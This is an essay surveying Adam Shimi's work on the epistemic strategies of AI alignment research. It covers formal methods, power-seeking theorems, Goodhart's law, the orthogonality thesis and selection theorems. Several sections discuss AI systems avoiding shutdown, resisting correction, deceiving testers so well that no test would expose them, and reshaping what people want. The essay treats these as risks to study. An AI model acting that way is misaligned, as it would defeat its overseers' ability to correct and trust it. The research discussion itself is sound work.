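# Adam Shimi's Epistemic Strategies of Alignment Research

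## Why Shimi thinks science and engineering lose their usual checks in alignment

Alignment researchers try to make AI systems, especially very capable ones, pursue what people intend. This is hard because developers cannot write their intentions directly into a system. They train it towards a measurable proxy for what they want, and a capable enough system may satisfy the proxy in ways nobody wanted, or resist correction while doing so. Researchers worry most about artificial general intelligence (AGI), systems that match or exceed people across most kinds of intellectual work. In 2021 they generally believed that no such system existed.

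Adam Shimi, a researcher with a doctorate in the theory of distributed computing, asked how anyone could learn about aligning machines that nobody had built. He answered in a series of posts on the Alignment Forum, a website for technical discussion of alignment. The first was *On Solving Problems Before They Appear* (2021), published in October. Two case studies followed within two weeks. One covered selection theorems, which are results about the properties agents acquire when some process selects them, and the other covered tradeoffs between a system's safety and its capabilities. The following February he began *Becoming Stronger as Epistemologist* (2022), a sequence recording two months he spent training himself in the methods of science. Later that year, at the alignment company Conjecture, he wrote about pluralism in method and about the assumptions that alignment researchers should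 watch.

Shimi opens the first post by imagining someone who has to find the cure for a disease that is coming but has not appeared yet. This person has no patients to examine, no data, even indirect data, and no way to test whether a drug helps. Shimi thinks alignment looks even more hopeless, because the problem is unlike any before it and will come from a technology that doesn't exist yet either. People still work on it. Some do pure theory, some study whichever current system most resembles the future ones, and others tinker with likely precursors such as large language models. Because these approaches differ so much, Shimi wanted to know how anyone could tell progress from "grasping at straws".

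### Epistemic strategies and their analysis

Shimi says these approaches differ in their *epistemic strategy*, the way a piece of research produces knowledge, whether or not its author states it. He compares a paper to a program whose output is knowledge about alignment. The epistemic strategy is the underlying algorithm or, more abstractly, the design pattern, a reusable outline of a solution that each programmer fills in differently. The most familiar strategy in the natural sciences is to build a model from observations, use it to make a prediction, and test that prediction. A good strategy helps, but an argument that follows one can still be wrong, just as a program built on a sound design pattern can still have bugs.

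Shimi therefore proposes *epistemic analysis*, which means writing out the steps of a strategy and the ways each step could fail. Shimi gives three reasons for doing this. Newcomers and people from other fields can see what a piece of research is for without already sharing its habits. Critics can focus on the step that the strategy most depends on. And the written strategies form a library that researchers can browse when they are stuck on a new problem.

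### What goes missing

Shimi takes his picture of science from the philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith, who describes it as a way of exposing theoretical ideas to observation. Scientists model, predict and test, though the tests can be very indirect. Chemists synthesise molecules never seen in nature to test the limits of their models, astronomers infer black holes from gravitational waves and the light of infalling matter, and historians of Rome compare texts with archaeological evidence. In every case, researchers check their claims against observations, and even a distant black hole has effects they can observe. Nobody has built an AGI, so researchers cannot check theories about it by observing it.

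Shimi describes engineering as tinkering. People try the best solution they can think of, watch it fail, fix it or start again, and repeat. His examples are cancer treatment and the building of the internet. Alignment researchers can tinker only with toy problems or with systems they think are analogous, so they never test a fix on the actual problem. Shimi adds that AGI may be dangerous enough to allow only one attempt.

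Science and engineering are normally such good tools that people can use them without much thought about why they work. Shimi's point is that in alignment this stops being true. Every experiment reaches the real problem through an analogy or an extrapolation, and someone has to defend that link separately. He draws three conclusions:

1. Methods from science and engineering have no automatic priority over other methods in alignment.
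2. Since knowledge here is so hard to ground, researchers should use every strategy they can get to work, including those of philosophy, theoretical computer science and the "pre-mortem", in which planners imagine that a project has failed and ask why.
3. They should make each strategy explicit and examine it, the respectable ones included.

Shimi wants people to take inspiration from science and engineering, and he does not claim that experiments on machine learning systems are useless. An earlier draft said that science and engineering could do nothing for alignment, but he withdrew that wording because it misstated his view. He objects to experimenters who assume that a respectable method makes their results relevant. He says this leads to a flurry of well-meant work that makes no progress on alignment and may speed up capabilities. He thinks the machine learning research that does address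 the problem tends to come from people who are careful about how they transfer these methods to alignment.

It also bothers Shimi that people dismiss research because of the type of method it uses, without examining the particular argument. Some critics dismiss conceptual alignment research, which is done mainly by argument, definition and mathematics, because its methods look odd. Others dismiss applied work because it uses current technology, having decided in advance that nothing learned from it could carry over. Teaching suffers too, because in Shimi's experience students who meet the field through only a few methods learn the vocabulary but then have trouble contributing or criticising.

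Of the three conclusions, the first is the best supported, provided that present systems are uncertain guides to future ones. The discussion of Shimi's assumptions considers whether the systems he had in mind are still missing. The advice to use everything is shakier, because the lack of a reliable check does not make an unchecked method informative. A commenter on the post who had studied the early universe as a doctoral student offered a discouraging parallel. Cosmologists who study the universe's first moments cannot experiment either, and they extrapolate far beyond where their knowledge is trustworthy. The commenter had found no method there worth borrowing. Colleagues relied on personal intuition, disagreed sharply about how to apply probability to possible histories of the universe, and made little attempt to settle the disagreement.

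Making reasoning explicit, as Shimi demands, partly remedies this. If the cosmologists had written out the steps behind their intuitions, they would at least have known where they disagreed, though they might still have had no way to find out who was right.

### Matching the strategy to the field

In 2022 Shimi developed the case for pluralism by criticizing Karl Popper, Thomas Kuhn and Paul Feyerabend, who frustrated him because each looked for a few simple rules to cover all of science. Copernicus and Galileo were right to keep a moving Earth despite apparent refutations, which conflicts with Popper's view that a theory should be dropped when it fails a test. Feyerabend saw exceptions to such rules and concluded that "anything goes", which ignores the regularities that do exist. A reader defended Kuhn, saying that he describes an early period in which several paradigms compete, and that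 alignment is in such a period now. Shimi argues that a strategy which works in one field may fail in another, and that researchers need to know which conditions it depends on, but he doesn't propose different notions of truth for different fields.

His example comes from the physicist Anthony Zee. When physicists must guess the function behind some data, they often assume it will be smooth and simple, such as a constant or an exponential. In physics this guess is usually right. We shouldn't expect it to be right for the functions that underlie advanced machine learning tasks or social processes, because the ones people have managed to infer are far more complicated. Physics has succeeded partly because physicists are talented and partly because their problems are relatively easy, so people who copy its habits in a harder field may be copying something that doesn't explain its success.

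This position is better than the one from October 2021. "Use everything" gives no guidance about when to stop trusting a method. The dull-function case shows that such guidance would describe a strategy, the circumstances that make it work, and a field where those circumstances fail. But it is only one example, and Shimi said that good descriptions of strategies and their circumstances were still missing and that he hoped to write them.

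### Is ordinary science any different?

Adam Shai, an experimental neuroscientist, doubted that alignment was so unusual. In a comment on Shimi's first post, he wrote that people in his own field are often unsure which experiment to do next or which features of the brain matter. They take ideas from philosophy, thought experiments, very simple models and results that are merely beautiful. They tell stories linking laboratory tasks to behaviour in the wild, and argue over whether they have learned anything about how the brain works. Shai granted, however, that brains exist and that neuroscientists can probe them.

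Shimi agreed with nearly all of this. He said that most disciplines use far more than the textbook cycle of model and test, and he hoped to borrow from them. But he still saw two differences in alignment: neither the problem nor the technology exists yet, and the work may be urgent. He suggested a closer comparison, a researcher who must cure a disease of the human brain with access only to the brains of our distant evolutionary ancestors.

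That distinction seems fair. Shai is right about how scientists find ideas, and alignment is not unusual in that respect. It differs in how researchers can test those ideas afterwards. A neuroscientist with a bad idea can go back to studying the brain and will eventually find out that the idea is wrong.

Shai also suggested that the strategies alignment needs belong to pure mathematics rather than theoretical computer science, but Shimi disagreed. He said that pure mathematicians study abstractions for their own sake and do not go back to check them against the world. Theoretical computer scientists work almost as abstractly, but they have to account for what computers can and cannot do. For example, they define a tractable problem as one that some algorithm solves in polynomial time, meaning that the number of steps grows no faster than a fixed power of the input's size. This definition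 is mathematically convenient because a procedure that calls several polynomial-time procedures a few times each is itself polynomial. But it also has the absurd result that a problem counts as tractable even if the exponent is enormous. Shimi said theorists accept this because the problems they have placed in the class have algorithms whose running time grows roughly as the cube of the input's size or slower. He saw the same trade-off between elegance and usefulness in alignment, and he went on to interpret several arguments about AI risk in terms of theoretical computer science.

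### Formal methods

Koen Holtman, an independent researcher with a background in industry, thought Shimi had left out the main strategy of modern engineering. Engineers today design a bridge by calculation, using materials science and applied mathematics, rather than by building one and seeing whether it falls down. They also deliberately build things they can analyse. Holtman complained that people on the forum discussed AGI as if it were an evolved creature. He said that framing may help to show that a problem exists but does little to solve it.

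Shimi replied that such calculation needs the science first. People built bridges by tinkering for thousands of years without that science, and alignment has no equivalent of materials science to calculate with. This answers the bridge example well, but Holtman was proposing something more specific. He had in mind formal methods, in which computer scientists state mathematically what a program must do and then prove that it does so. He thought researchers could use them to prove safety properties straight away, before anyone built an AGI.

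Shimi, who had trained in a formal methods laboratory, called formal methods "abysmally slow" and "abysmally weak" for alignment. As an example of slowness he cited CompCert, a verified compiler for most of the programming language C, which by his account took researchers two years. He called them weak because a proof only shows that a program meets a stated requirement, and he thought specifying alignment was about as hard as settling whether P equals NP, which complexity theorists had failed to do for decades. He also thought companies seldom pay for proofs unless lives are visibly at stake, and that most people building AGI did not believe lives were. He expected deep learning to produce AGI in 15 to 30 years, and a formally verified alternative to take a century or two.

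Holtman answered that he wanted to develop program and proof together, not verify millions of lines of finished code. In his tradition, which takes its slogan from the computer scientist Edsger Dijkstra, the next line of the proof often determines the next line of code. Researchers could define one useful safety property at a time, rather than all of human morality at once, and look for mechanisms that ensure that property whatever learning algorithm the system uses. He thought such a proof would be worth two years of work, and that the work should be done before AGI arrived.

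Holtman backed this with a reading list, which is more mixed than his optimism suggests. It includes a 2016 paper by Laurent Orseau and Stuart Armstrong that proves a property concerning safe interruption for some learning systems. It also includes a 2015 paper from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute on corrigibility, roughly an agent's willingness to accept correction. That paper helped define the desired properties but reported a failure to design an agent with all of them. Holtman also conceded that many machine learning researchers were waiting for a mathematical breakthrough before they could learn much about the safety of deep neural networks through analysis. His argument that AI is simpler than a web browser, because a learning algorithm fits in a few lines of pseudocode, is weaker. Those lines describe the training, while the trained system's behavior depends on a vast number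 of learned values that no programmer wrote.

### The proofs of 2026

Shimi's complaint about speed is much less convincing now. In September 2026 the AI company Anthropic published the first complete computer-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, which says that aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ has no solution in positive integers when n is greater than 2. According to Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem* (2026), dozens of agents running its model Claude wrote 13 million lines in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. They finished in 11 days, with occasional high-level instructions from one researcher, while mathematicians had expected the job to take years. One of those mathematicians held a five-year grant for the same work, according to The Next Web's *The man paid to prove Fermat by hand says Claude did it*.

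*Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2* (Lance Martin and colleagues, 2026) describes a second, faster run in which a team of 1,000 agents reproduced the proof in 28.7 hours, in one-seventh of the length and with no researcher steering. The agents had a head start, including 47 lemmas from the earlier proof.

The company Axiom Math took on something larger, the classification of finite simple groups, which lists the basic building blocks of finite symmetry. Some 100 mathematicians wrote the original proof, which fills about 15,000 pages. Axiom's *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* (2026) reports that staff directing dozens of agents translated it into 43.1 million lines of Lean in 24 days.

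In 2021 Shimi told Holtman that even a gain of one or two orders of magnitude over existing proof assistants would leave formal work far slower than ordinary software development. Compared with the five-year grant, the 11-day run was about 165 times as fast, and the second run was faster still. None of these projects verified a piece of software, and a compiler is a different kind of object from a theorem. But CompCert was slow largely because people had to spell out every step for a machine, and machines now do that work. Shimi treated deep learning and formal methods as competing approaches, with formal methods taking a century longer, but deep learning systems ended up writing the proofs.

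His point about specification still holds, as the same projects show. Martin and colleagues gave their agents 60 statements to prove, including the final theorem, along with the definitions those statements use. *The Classification of Finite Simple Groups, formalized in Lean* (2026), by Cureton, Ilin and colleagues, likewise shows an initial blueprint that the agents received, in a project that draws on 715 papers and books. Lean can confirm that a proof establishes a statement, but not that the statement is the one people meant. Anthropic dealt with that by using a program to compare its version of Fermat's theorem with the version already in Mathlib, the mathematicians' shared library. Alignment has no such reference version, because nobody has written down "this system pursues what people intend" in a form that others accept as correct.

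Formalisation does catch some bad statements. Axiom found 34 noteworthy places where its proof had to depart from the published record, as well as many minor slips such as dropped hypotheses. Formalisation exposes a false theorem because the proof fails, but it doesn't show when a safety property is true of a system yet fails to capture safety, because that proof still succeeds.

Holtman's modest version is therefore more promising than it was in 2021. If researchers can define one narrow property in a mathematical model of an agent, such as that it gains nothing by preventing its own shutdown, proving or refuting it may now take only days, so they can try many definitions and discard the bad ones. They would still have to show that a trained network behaves like the agent in the model. *AI alignment at which abstraction level*, a LessWrong post by a newcomer to alignment who favours formal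 verification, argues that complex implementations resist proof because they either do not exist yet or are "diabolically unstructured". Researchers therefore need observation and experiment on whatever systems are available.

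## Four AI-risk arguments read through theoretical computer science

Theoretical computer scientists study what step-by-step procedures can compute, and how much time or memory the computation takes. Complexity theorists, a group within the field, classify problems by the time or memory they require, and often learn something even when they fail to solve one. In *On Solving Problems Before They Appear*, Shimi used their techniques to interpret three well-known arguments about AI risk, and later the same month he used another to repair a fourth. Holtman thought complexity theory was the wrong part of the field to copy because it does not help anyone design a system, but Shimi was analysing existing arguments.

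### Convergent subgoals and smoothed analysis

The philosopher Nick Bostrom argues that some subgoals, such as staying in operation or gaining resources, help with a very wide range of final goals. An AI system might therefore resist shutdown because it can't finish its task once it is off. Bostrom's claim is about most goals, not all, so testing it requires a way to count goals.

Shimi compares the claim with a puzzle about the simplex algorithm, a standard method for finding the best plan under linear constraints. The algorithm is fast in practice, yet theorists have constructed inputs on which it takes exponential time. Spielman and Teng, in *Smoothed Analysis of Algorithms*, explain the gap by adding a little random noise to the input. They average the running time T over small random changes to an input x, and then look for the x with the worst average:

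max over x of E[T(x + noise)]

For the simplex algorithm, this worst average grows only polynomially with input size. Shimi pictures the slow inputs as steep, narrow peaks in a flat landscape, so even someone who aimed at a peak would usually miss it.

In *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (2019), Turner, Smith and colleagues turned Bostrom's claim into theorems. They model an agent that moves between a finite number of states, each with its own reward. For any reward function, they form its *orbit*, the set of all reward functions that assign the same rewards to the states in some order. One action beats another for "most" goals if at least as many reward functions in the orbit favour the first as favour the second.

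Suppose an agent's first move either commits it to outcome A or keeps both B and C open. The rewards are 3, 2 and 1, and only the final outcome counts.

| Reward at A | Reward at B | Reward at C | Better first move |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2 | 1 | Go to A |
| 3 | 1 | 2 | Go to A |
| 2 | 3 | 1 | Keep options open |
| 2 | 1 | 3 | Keep options open |
| 1 | 3 | 2 | Keep options open |
| 1 | 2 | 3 | Keep options open |

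Keeping options open is better in four cases out of six. The general proof pairs cases. If an assignment makes A best, swapping the rewards of A and B produces one that makes keeping options open better. Each case where A is best is therefore matched by one where it isn't, and this example has two more where it isn't. The theorems apply when such a swap turns the set of futures behind one action into part of the set behind the other. Shutdown often resembles A, a single state that the agent can never leave, so avoiding it is better under most reward assignments in the orbit.

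With n alternatives to A, the share that favours keeping options open is n/(n + 1). In *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power*, Turner and Tadepalli (2022) likewise found that the tendency strengthens as the environment offers more such swaps. They suggest that perhaps one reward function in a million would make it best for Pac-Man to die immediately.

In Shimi's comparison, goals without convergent subgoals are the narrow peaks. Users of the simplex algorithm want to miss the peaks, while AI developers want to hit them, but the reasoning about the landscape is the same. Shimi also stresses that neither Bostrom nor Turner claimed to know how people choose goals in practice, so he suggests two ways to challenge their arguments. A critic could argue that developers aim at the peaks and are good at hitting them, or that they choose from a smaller set of goals in which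 the peaks are broader, such as one limited to small permutations of the original goal. If the original goal ranks A best and the only permitted change is to swap B and C, neither of the two possible goals favours keeping options open.

The second objection seriously weakens the analogy. Spielman and Teng add small noise, whereas a full permutation can exchange the best outcome for the worst. To smooth the example properly, we would change each reward slightly. If the rewards start at 3, 2 and 1 and no error exceeds 0.4, A is worth at least 2.6 and B at most 2.4, so A always wins and the peak is broad. The peak would be narrow if A were only just ahead, or if the agent had thousands of alternatives and the errors had no upper limit. In the latter case, one of the alternatives would probably beat A by mistake. We can't tell from the theorems which of these cases resembles a real system. Turner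 and colleagues concede that some members of an orbit are more likely than others and that designers usually try to specify a good reward, though they add that this may be hard.

In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, Thorstad (2026) makes the same objection. An agent acts on the values it has, so the permuted values matter only if the agent could easily have ended up with them. Thorstad imagines assigning a value of 1 to helping an old lady across the street and −100 to robbing her. The reversed values are mathematically possible, but it isn't mere luck that he lacks them. Adding blackmail and murder to the list creates many more permutations that favour crime without making him much more likely to commit a crime.

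Thorstad also shows that the count depends on how the modeller defines the states. He replaces the shutdown state with Dreamland, a large network of harmless states that the agent can enter but never leave. By the same theorem, most goals now favour entering Dreamland. In the example above, splitting A into ten versions would put the best outcome on A's side in ten-twelfths of the assignments. A sensible agent might realise that the ten versions are one outcome, in which case the number of states is a poor guide to its behaviour.

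Turner had come to a similar view by 2024, when he wrote in *Many arguments for AI x-risk are wrong* that he had "misdirected thousands of hours" proving these theorems. He described both papers as irrelevant counting arguments. He had treated reward as something a trained system tries to maximise, when in modern methods it mainly controls how strongly each experience changes the network.

Turner also gives an example where counting fails. Researchers trained a network on 992 of the 100 million four-digit addition problems. Such networks learn to solve new problems, even though almost every function that fits those 992 answers gets the rest wrong. A count of functions would wrongly predict that the network memorises its examples and fails on new ones. Training strongly favours some functions over others, and Turner thinks a sound argument would require measuring how many parameter settings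 produce each kind of behaviour, which is much harder.

The theorems keep some value despite his essay, which is about language models that nobody has deliberately trained to pursue goals. In his note on the second paper, Turner says that the results are informative about decision-makers that choose by outcomes, such as how many diamonds a choice will produce. That paper also drops the assumption that agents behave optimally. It requires only that the system be "retargetable", meaning roughly that a change of goal can redirect its behaviour. The theorems therefore support the claim that *if* training produces a system that plans for outcomes, and *if* its goal is close to an arbitrary draw from the orbit, the system will probably avoid shutdown. Both conditions concern training, which the theorems do not model. Turner and colleagues only conjecture the further step from avoiding shutdown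 to taking resources at other agents' expense.

### Goodhart's law and reductions

When people try hard to maximise a measurable proxy for a goal, the proxy tends to stop tracking the goal. Alignment researchers use this tendency, known as Goodhart's law, to argue that small errors in specifying a goal can have very bad results. Shimi's example is someone who puts on running shoes for every run and at no other time. Putting on the shoes is a good proxy for running until the runner tries to maximise it and spends the day putting them on and taking them off.

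Goodhart's law seems to require a fixed objective that the proxy misses, and people may not have one. Shimi observes that he no longer wants quite what he wanted ten years earlier. He responds with a *reduction*. A theorist reduces problem A to problem B by showing that any solution to B would yield a solution to A, so if A is impossible, B must be too. For example, anyone who can run a marathon can run 5 km, so someone who can't run 5 km can't run a marathon. Shimi suggests that hitting a fixed target is like the 5 km and hitting a moving one is like the marathon. If the law makes the fixed case hard, the moving case is at least as hard, and nobody has to settle whether true values exist. He grants that people dispute whether the moving case is harder, and he wants the debate to focus on that.

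The reduction works for the general problem, because a method that could hit every target, moving or not, could hit the ones that stay still. But this doesn't show that every moving target is hard to hit. If an archer can shoot 10 metres, a target fixed at 12 metres is out of range, but one that swings between 8 and 12 metres comes into range on every pass. Likewise, in complexity theory, finding values that make a logical formula true is hard in general, as far as anyone knows, but a fast method exists for formulas built from clauses of only two terms. Human values are one particular moving target, so Shimi's argument needs a further premise about how they move.

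Some changes in what people want make the task easier, but nobody should welcome them. A system can succeed by changing people so that they want whatever it gives them. An argument about difficulty doesn't capture this danger, because by that measure the problem has become easier.

Shimi's reduction also depends on how strong the evidence is that the fixed case is hard. Goodhart's law is an observed tendency with exceptions. Optimizing a proxy may do no harm if the proxy is good enough or the optimization is weak enough.

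### The orthogonality thesis and the barriers to P versus NP

Bostrom's *orthogonality thesis* holds that competence and final goals are independent, so a system of almost any ability could have almost any goal. He uses it to answer people who expect alignment to happen by itself because a very competent system would work out what we really meant and correct its own behaviour. A system with the goal of maximising paperclips might understand that its makers would hate the result and carry on anyway, because it doesn't care what they want.

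Shimi compares the thesis to the barriers around the P versus NP question in complexity theory. P is the class of problems that a computer can solve in polynomial time, and NP is the class whose solutions it can *check* in polynomial time. Most theorists believe that the classes differ, but nobody has proved it. Theorists have proved, however, that three kinds of technique cannot settle the question by themselves. One of these barriers involves giving every computer an "oracle", a hypothetical device that answers some type of question in a single step. In 1975 theorists constructed one oracle with which P equals NP and another with which it doesn't. A method of proof that works equally well with any oracle can't settle the question, because it would have to give the same answer in both cases.

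A complexity theorist can use the barriers to reject a hopeless proof quickly. Shimi thinks alignment researchers can use the orthogonality thesis in the same way, to reject any argument that derives good goals from competence alone. Minor exceptions don't prevent this use. Bostrom, for example, accepts that some goals may require a minimum of competence. To refute the thesis as a barrier, a critic would have to show that competence by itself leads to good goals, perhaps by arguing that any sufficiently intelligent being discovers moral truths and that knowing them is enough to motivate it.

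The comparison makes the thesis look more secure than it is, because the barriers are theorems and the thesis rests on argument. In one common argument, we imagine a planner that searches for ways to reach a goal, and then give it a different goal. This is convincing for a program that stores its goal separately, but less clearly so for a neural network, which acquires its abilities and its aims in the same training. Still, the possibility of a competent system with bad aims refutes the claim that competence *guarantees* good ones, though not the weaker claim that the training which makes present systems competent usually gives them decent aims as well.

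Thorstad makes an argument of each kind. He asked GPT-4o to suppose that it was a superintelligent computer whose only aim was to cure cancer as quickly as possible, and asked whether it would give everyone tumours to speed up research. The model answered no and gave moral reasons. That answer is evidence of understanding, so the barrier applies when it is used to argue about goals. But Thorstad also argues that broad training narrows the range of goals a system is likely to acquire. The barrier doesn't apply to that argument, and only evidence from trained systems can settle it.

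P versus NP is still open, as The News International's *AI and P vs NP problem* (2026) noted in late November, but AI has settled an algebraic version of it. Computational Complexity's *VP ≠ VNP* (2026), a blog post by the theorist Lance Fortnow, describes Anthropic's computer-checked proof. The proof shows that any circuit of additions and multiplications that computes the permanent of an n × n matrix must have size at least 2^Ω((log n)^(4/3)), which grows faster than any polynomial. The permanent is a sum of products that differs from the determinant only in its signs. The proof doesn't settle P versus NP because, as Naru News' *What is the VP ≠ VNP conjecture* (2026) explains, such a circuit must give the right formula for all numbers. An ordinary computer has more room for shortcuts because it handles only strings of 0s and 1s.

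OpenAI's refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis the same autumn, which Aaronson (2026) mentions in *Podcast about the Topic*, better illustrates the status of the orthogonality thesis. Theorists had assumed without proof that certain logic problems take exponential time to solve, and had based many other results on this assumption. The orthogonality thesis is also a plausible premise that people build on without a proof.

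### Safety-capabilities tradeoffs and impossibility proofs

In October 2021 Steve Byrnes, an alignment researcher, argued that every proposal for safe AGI involves safety-capabilities tradeoffs, choices where more safety costs some capability, speed or money. He pictured these as dials, and expected that ambition and competition would lead some people to turn theirs the wrong way. But he wanted critics to ask how costly a proposal's dials were, and to stop rejecting proposals merely for having them. He gave four examples:

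- **Testing:** more tests before release catch more problems, but they use staff, money and computing power that could go into the next system.
- **Human oversight:** a system that waits for people to understand and approve its plans is safer and slower.
- **Resources:** internet access, money and extra computers make a system more capable, and make any failure harder to contain.
- **Norms and laws:** a system that follows them cautiously will sometimes pass up an action that would have worked very well.

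Shimi objected that a list of examples is a poor way to prove that something is inevitable, since the author may have picked convenient ones. But he noticed that Byrnes had listed places where a tradeoff could arise in *any* proposal. Byrnes still needed an argument that at least one of them must arise in *every* proposal. To find one, Shimi borrowed a method from the computer scientist Nancy Lynch, who had surveyed a hundred impossibility proofs. Lynch advises researchers to alternate between trying to prove that something is impossible and trying to build it, because the reason one attempt fails may apply to all of them. Her own hunches about which way a result would go had been wrong about half the time.

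A counterexample to Byrnes would be a proposal for which even the people most worried about safety agree that nothing more needs doing. Shimi sees two ways this could happen. Further precautions might be useless, for example because the system deceives people so well that no test would expose it. He answers that the tradeoff then reappears at a higher level, because the worried people would say not to build or release the system at all. Alternatively, everyone might be completely certain that the proposal will work, which he considers extremely unlikely. He doesn't claim to have proved Byrnes right, because nobody can yet define the terms precisely enough for a proof.

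Shimi missed a third type, in which the safer choice is also the more capable one. Developers align their models with reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's judgements of its answers. In a 2024 essay, Turner credits the same method with making GPT-4 possible. Some developers can also improve both safety and capability by replacing badly chosen precautions. Redwood Research's *Efficient tradeoffs and the safety-usefulness tradeoff model* describes developers who adopt safety measures to satisfy regulators, staff or the public, and so may not choose the ones that reduce risk most for the usefulness lost. Such a developer could switch to a precaution that reduces risk more and limits usefulness less.

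This refutes Shimi's argument as he wrote it, but Byrnes's conclusion probably still holds. Byrnes had already allowed that some testing helps capabilities. He argues that the tradeoff begins once a developer has done all the testing that capability alone would justify. A proposal would avoid the tradeoff only if, on all four dials, precautions beyond what capability justifies added no safety. That is hard to believe about money and internet access, which give a capable system more ways both to succeed and to do damage.

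How much the dials matter therefore depends on their cost, which Byrnes calls the *alignment tax*. The tax is 0% if safety costs nothing, and infinite if people know how to build unsafe AGI but not safe AGI. He would reject a proposal if the safe system could not match the unsafe one with any amount of extra time or money, and was also too weak to help with advanced safety research. Otherwise, he thought, the lower the tax the better. Holtman disagreed. He argued that regulators must be able to force selfish developers to use a dial, so they care more about whether outsiders can check its setting. Byrnes agreed that checking matters but said cost does too, since more people will evade a tax of 80% than one of 0.1%.

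## Selection theorems and the dispute over deep theories

In September 2021 John Wentworth, an independent alignment researcher, proposed a programme for finding out what kind of thing an agent is. Theorists usually represent an agent's goals with a *utility function*, which gives every outcome a number, but Wentworth doubted that this quite fits people or trained AI systems. He also did not think researchers could simply pick whatever form was convenient. The wrong form could misrepresent an agent's goals, just as a single estimate can misrepresent a forecast. If a weather model predicts that tomorrow will be either 10 or 30 degrees, a single estimate may be 20, which is unlikely according to the model.

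Wentworth therefore wanted to derive the right form from the process that produces the agent, such as evolution, the training of a neural network or competition for profit. A *selection theorem* is a result about which kinds of agent such a process favours in a broad class of environments. On 18 October Shimi published an analysis of the idea as an epistemic strategy, explaining how to prove, apply and attack such a theorem.

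### The parts of a selection theorem

Shimi divides a selection theorem into a selection pressure, a class of environments, and a condition that agents must meet to be selected. Coherence arguments, the best-known examples, have all three. An agent that prefers A to B, B to C and C to A might pay $1 whenever it can swap an item for one it prefers. If it starts with A, it pays to swap A for C, then C for B, then B for A, and ends up with A again but $3 poorer. Coherence theorems show that, under certain assumptions, an agent avoids every such sure loss only if it acts as though it were maximising *expected utility*, the average utility of the possible outcomes, weighted by probability.

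"No sure losses" is a selection *criterion*. It describes which agents survive but doesn't explain what removes the others. Natural selection and machine learning are selection *mechanisms*, the processes that remove them. Every mechanism implies a criterion, but a theorist can state a criterion that no real process enforces. Anyone who applies a coherence theorem therefore has to explain why agents that lose money would disappear, perhaps because competitors exploit them. Shimi also warns that a criterion can have the conclusion hidden in it. This is a real risk because theorists tend to work backwards from the behaviour they want to derive to a criterion that only such behaviour satisfies.

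The class of environments is one of the theorem's assumptions, and Shimi thought Wentworth's wording obscured this. If the environment offers only swaps between A and B, the agent pays at most once and its circular preferences never ruin it. The proof needs an environment that offers all three swaps, and a general theorem needs one that can penalize every possible inconsistency. A wider class of environments makes the theorem easier to prove but harder to apply, because someone has to show that the real world contains all the opportunities the theorem assumes. Shimi advises using the smallest class that still forces the agent to be consistent.

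Coherence theorems have other assumptions that real agents may not satisfy, and Wentworth thought these were the main reason the theorems fail for people. One is that the agent has no internal state. An agent with a memory could refuse to take back anything it had already given up, so it would never complete the circle of swaps. Rohin Shah, who edited a newsletter on alignment research, pointed out that the argument also needs a resource, like money, that the agent values only as a means. An agent that wanted to be rid of its money would lose nothing by paying for all three swaps.

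### From behaviour to structure

Even where it applies, a coherence theorem constrains only what an agent does. One agent might calculate the utility of every option while another looks up its choices in an enormous table, and the two could make identical trades. Shimi and Wentworth wanted structural constraints, such as a proof that selected agents contain a separate model of the world that connects to their other parts in a known way. Researchers could then predict more precisely how a system might go wrong and design safeguards around its parts. Shimi thought this would restore some of what science and engineering lose in alignment, because people would know something about how the technology works before it exists. Wentworth added that it would allow a lot of experimental work. Researchers worried about unintended goals inside a trained network did not know what to look for, and he considered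 this a major obstacle.

A structural theorem can offer only probabilities, because a search may always hit on some odd agent that does the job without the expected structure. Shimi lists four ways to argue that most selected agents will have it, and a way to attack each:

| Argument for the structure | Possible attack |
|---|---|
| The selection process finds structured agents more easily | It finds many unstructured agents easily too |
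| Most agents that pass the selection are structured | They are not a majority |
| Structured agents are easier to sample from those that pass | The real set of passing agents is different, and unstructured ones are easier to sample from it |
| A proposed way of sampling agents almost always yields structured ones | Real selection finds other agents, or finds the same ones with different probabilities |

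Wentworth argues from ease of finding. Some good solutions are "broad", meaning they still work after small changes to the system's settings. Evolution and neural network training find broad solutions more easily and keep them more reliably, and Wentworth suggests that these solutions may mostly be agents made of separate modules. This argument is more promising than arguing from a majority, because training doesn't choose evenly among the candidates, a problem Turner identified with counting arguments. But it depends on the details of the selection mechanism, so a single theorem of this kind is unlikely to cover evolution, markets and neural networks.

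Once a theorem applies, someone still has to work out what its conclusion means for the real system. Shimi believed that most applications of theorems to the world go wrong at this step. He had seen other people take it and had taken it himself, but he couldn't describe a method for doing it well.

The *good regulator theorem* of 1970 proves much less than people claim. Under strong assumptions, it establishes that the best controller behaves deterministically. People cite it as proof that anything that controls a system well must contain a model of that system, but a controller that does the same thing in every situation would count as a "model" under the theorem.

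### Do general agents contain world models?

That criticism of the good regulator theorem appears in a paper that tries to do better. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, consider an agent that receives goals made up of steps, such as reaching one state and then another. The number of steps is the goal's depth, n. The agent counts as competent if, for every goal up to that depth,

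P(agent achieves the goal) ≥ (1 − δ) × P(the best possible agent achieves it)

where δ is the failure rate they allow. They prove that anyone who can question such an agent can reconstruct how its environment works. If an action leads from one state to another with true probability p, the error in the reconstructed probability is at most

√(2p(1 − p) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)))

The proof works by offering the agent bets. Suppose a robot's key opens a door 70% of the time. The robot's goal is either to press a red button and then have the key work at most k times in ten tries, or to press a blue button and then have it work more than k times. A perfect agent presses blue for every k up to 6 and red from 7 onwards, because 7 is the smallest k for which "at most k" is the likelier result. An observer can therefore infer the 70% from the agent's switch at 7 out of 10.

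Deeper goals allow more tries and a more precise estimate. For an event with a true probability of 50% and an allowed failure rate of 10%, the greatest possible error is about 11 percentage points at depth 50 and about 3 at depth 500. Rare events are harder to estimate. At depth 50, the error for an event with a probability of 1% can be about 2 points, so the agent might treat the event as impossible. An agent that pursues only immediate results need not contain any model.

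Richens and colleagues also tested the method on agents in a random environment with 20 states and 5 actions. These agents failed completely at some goals, which violates the theorem's assumption, but the reconstruction was still accurate on average and improved with depth at roughly the predicted rate.

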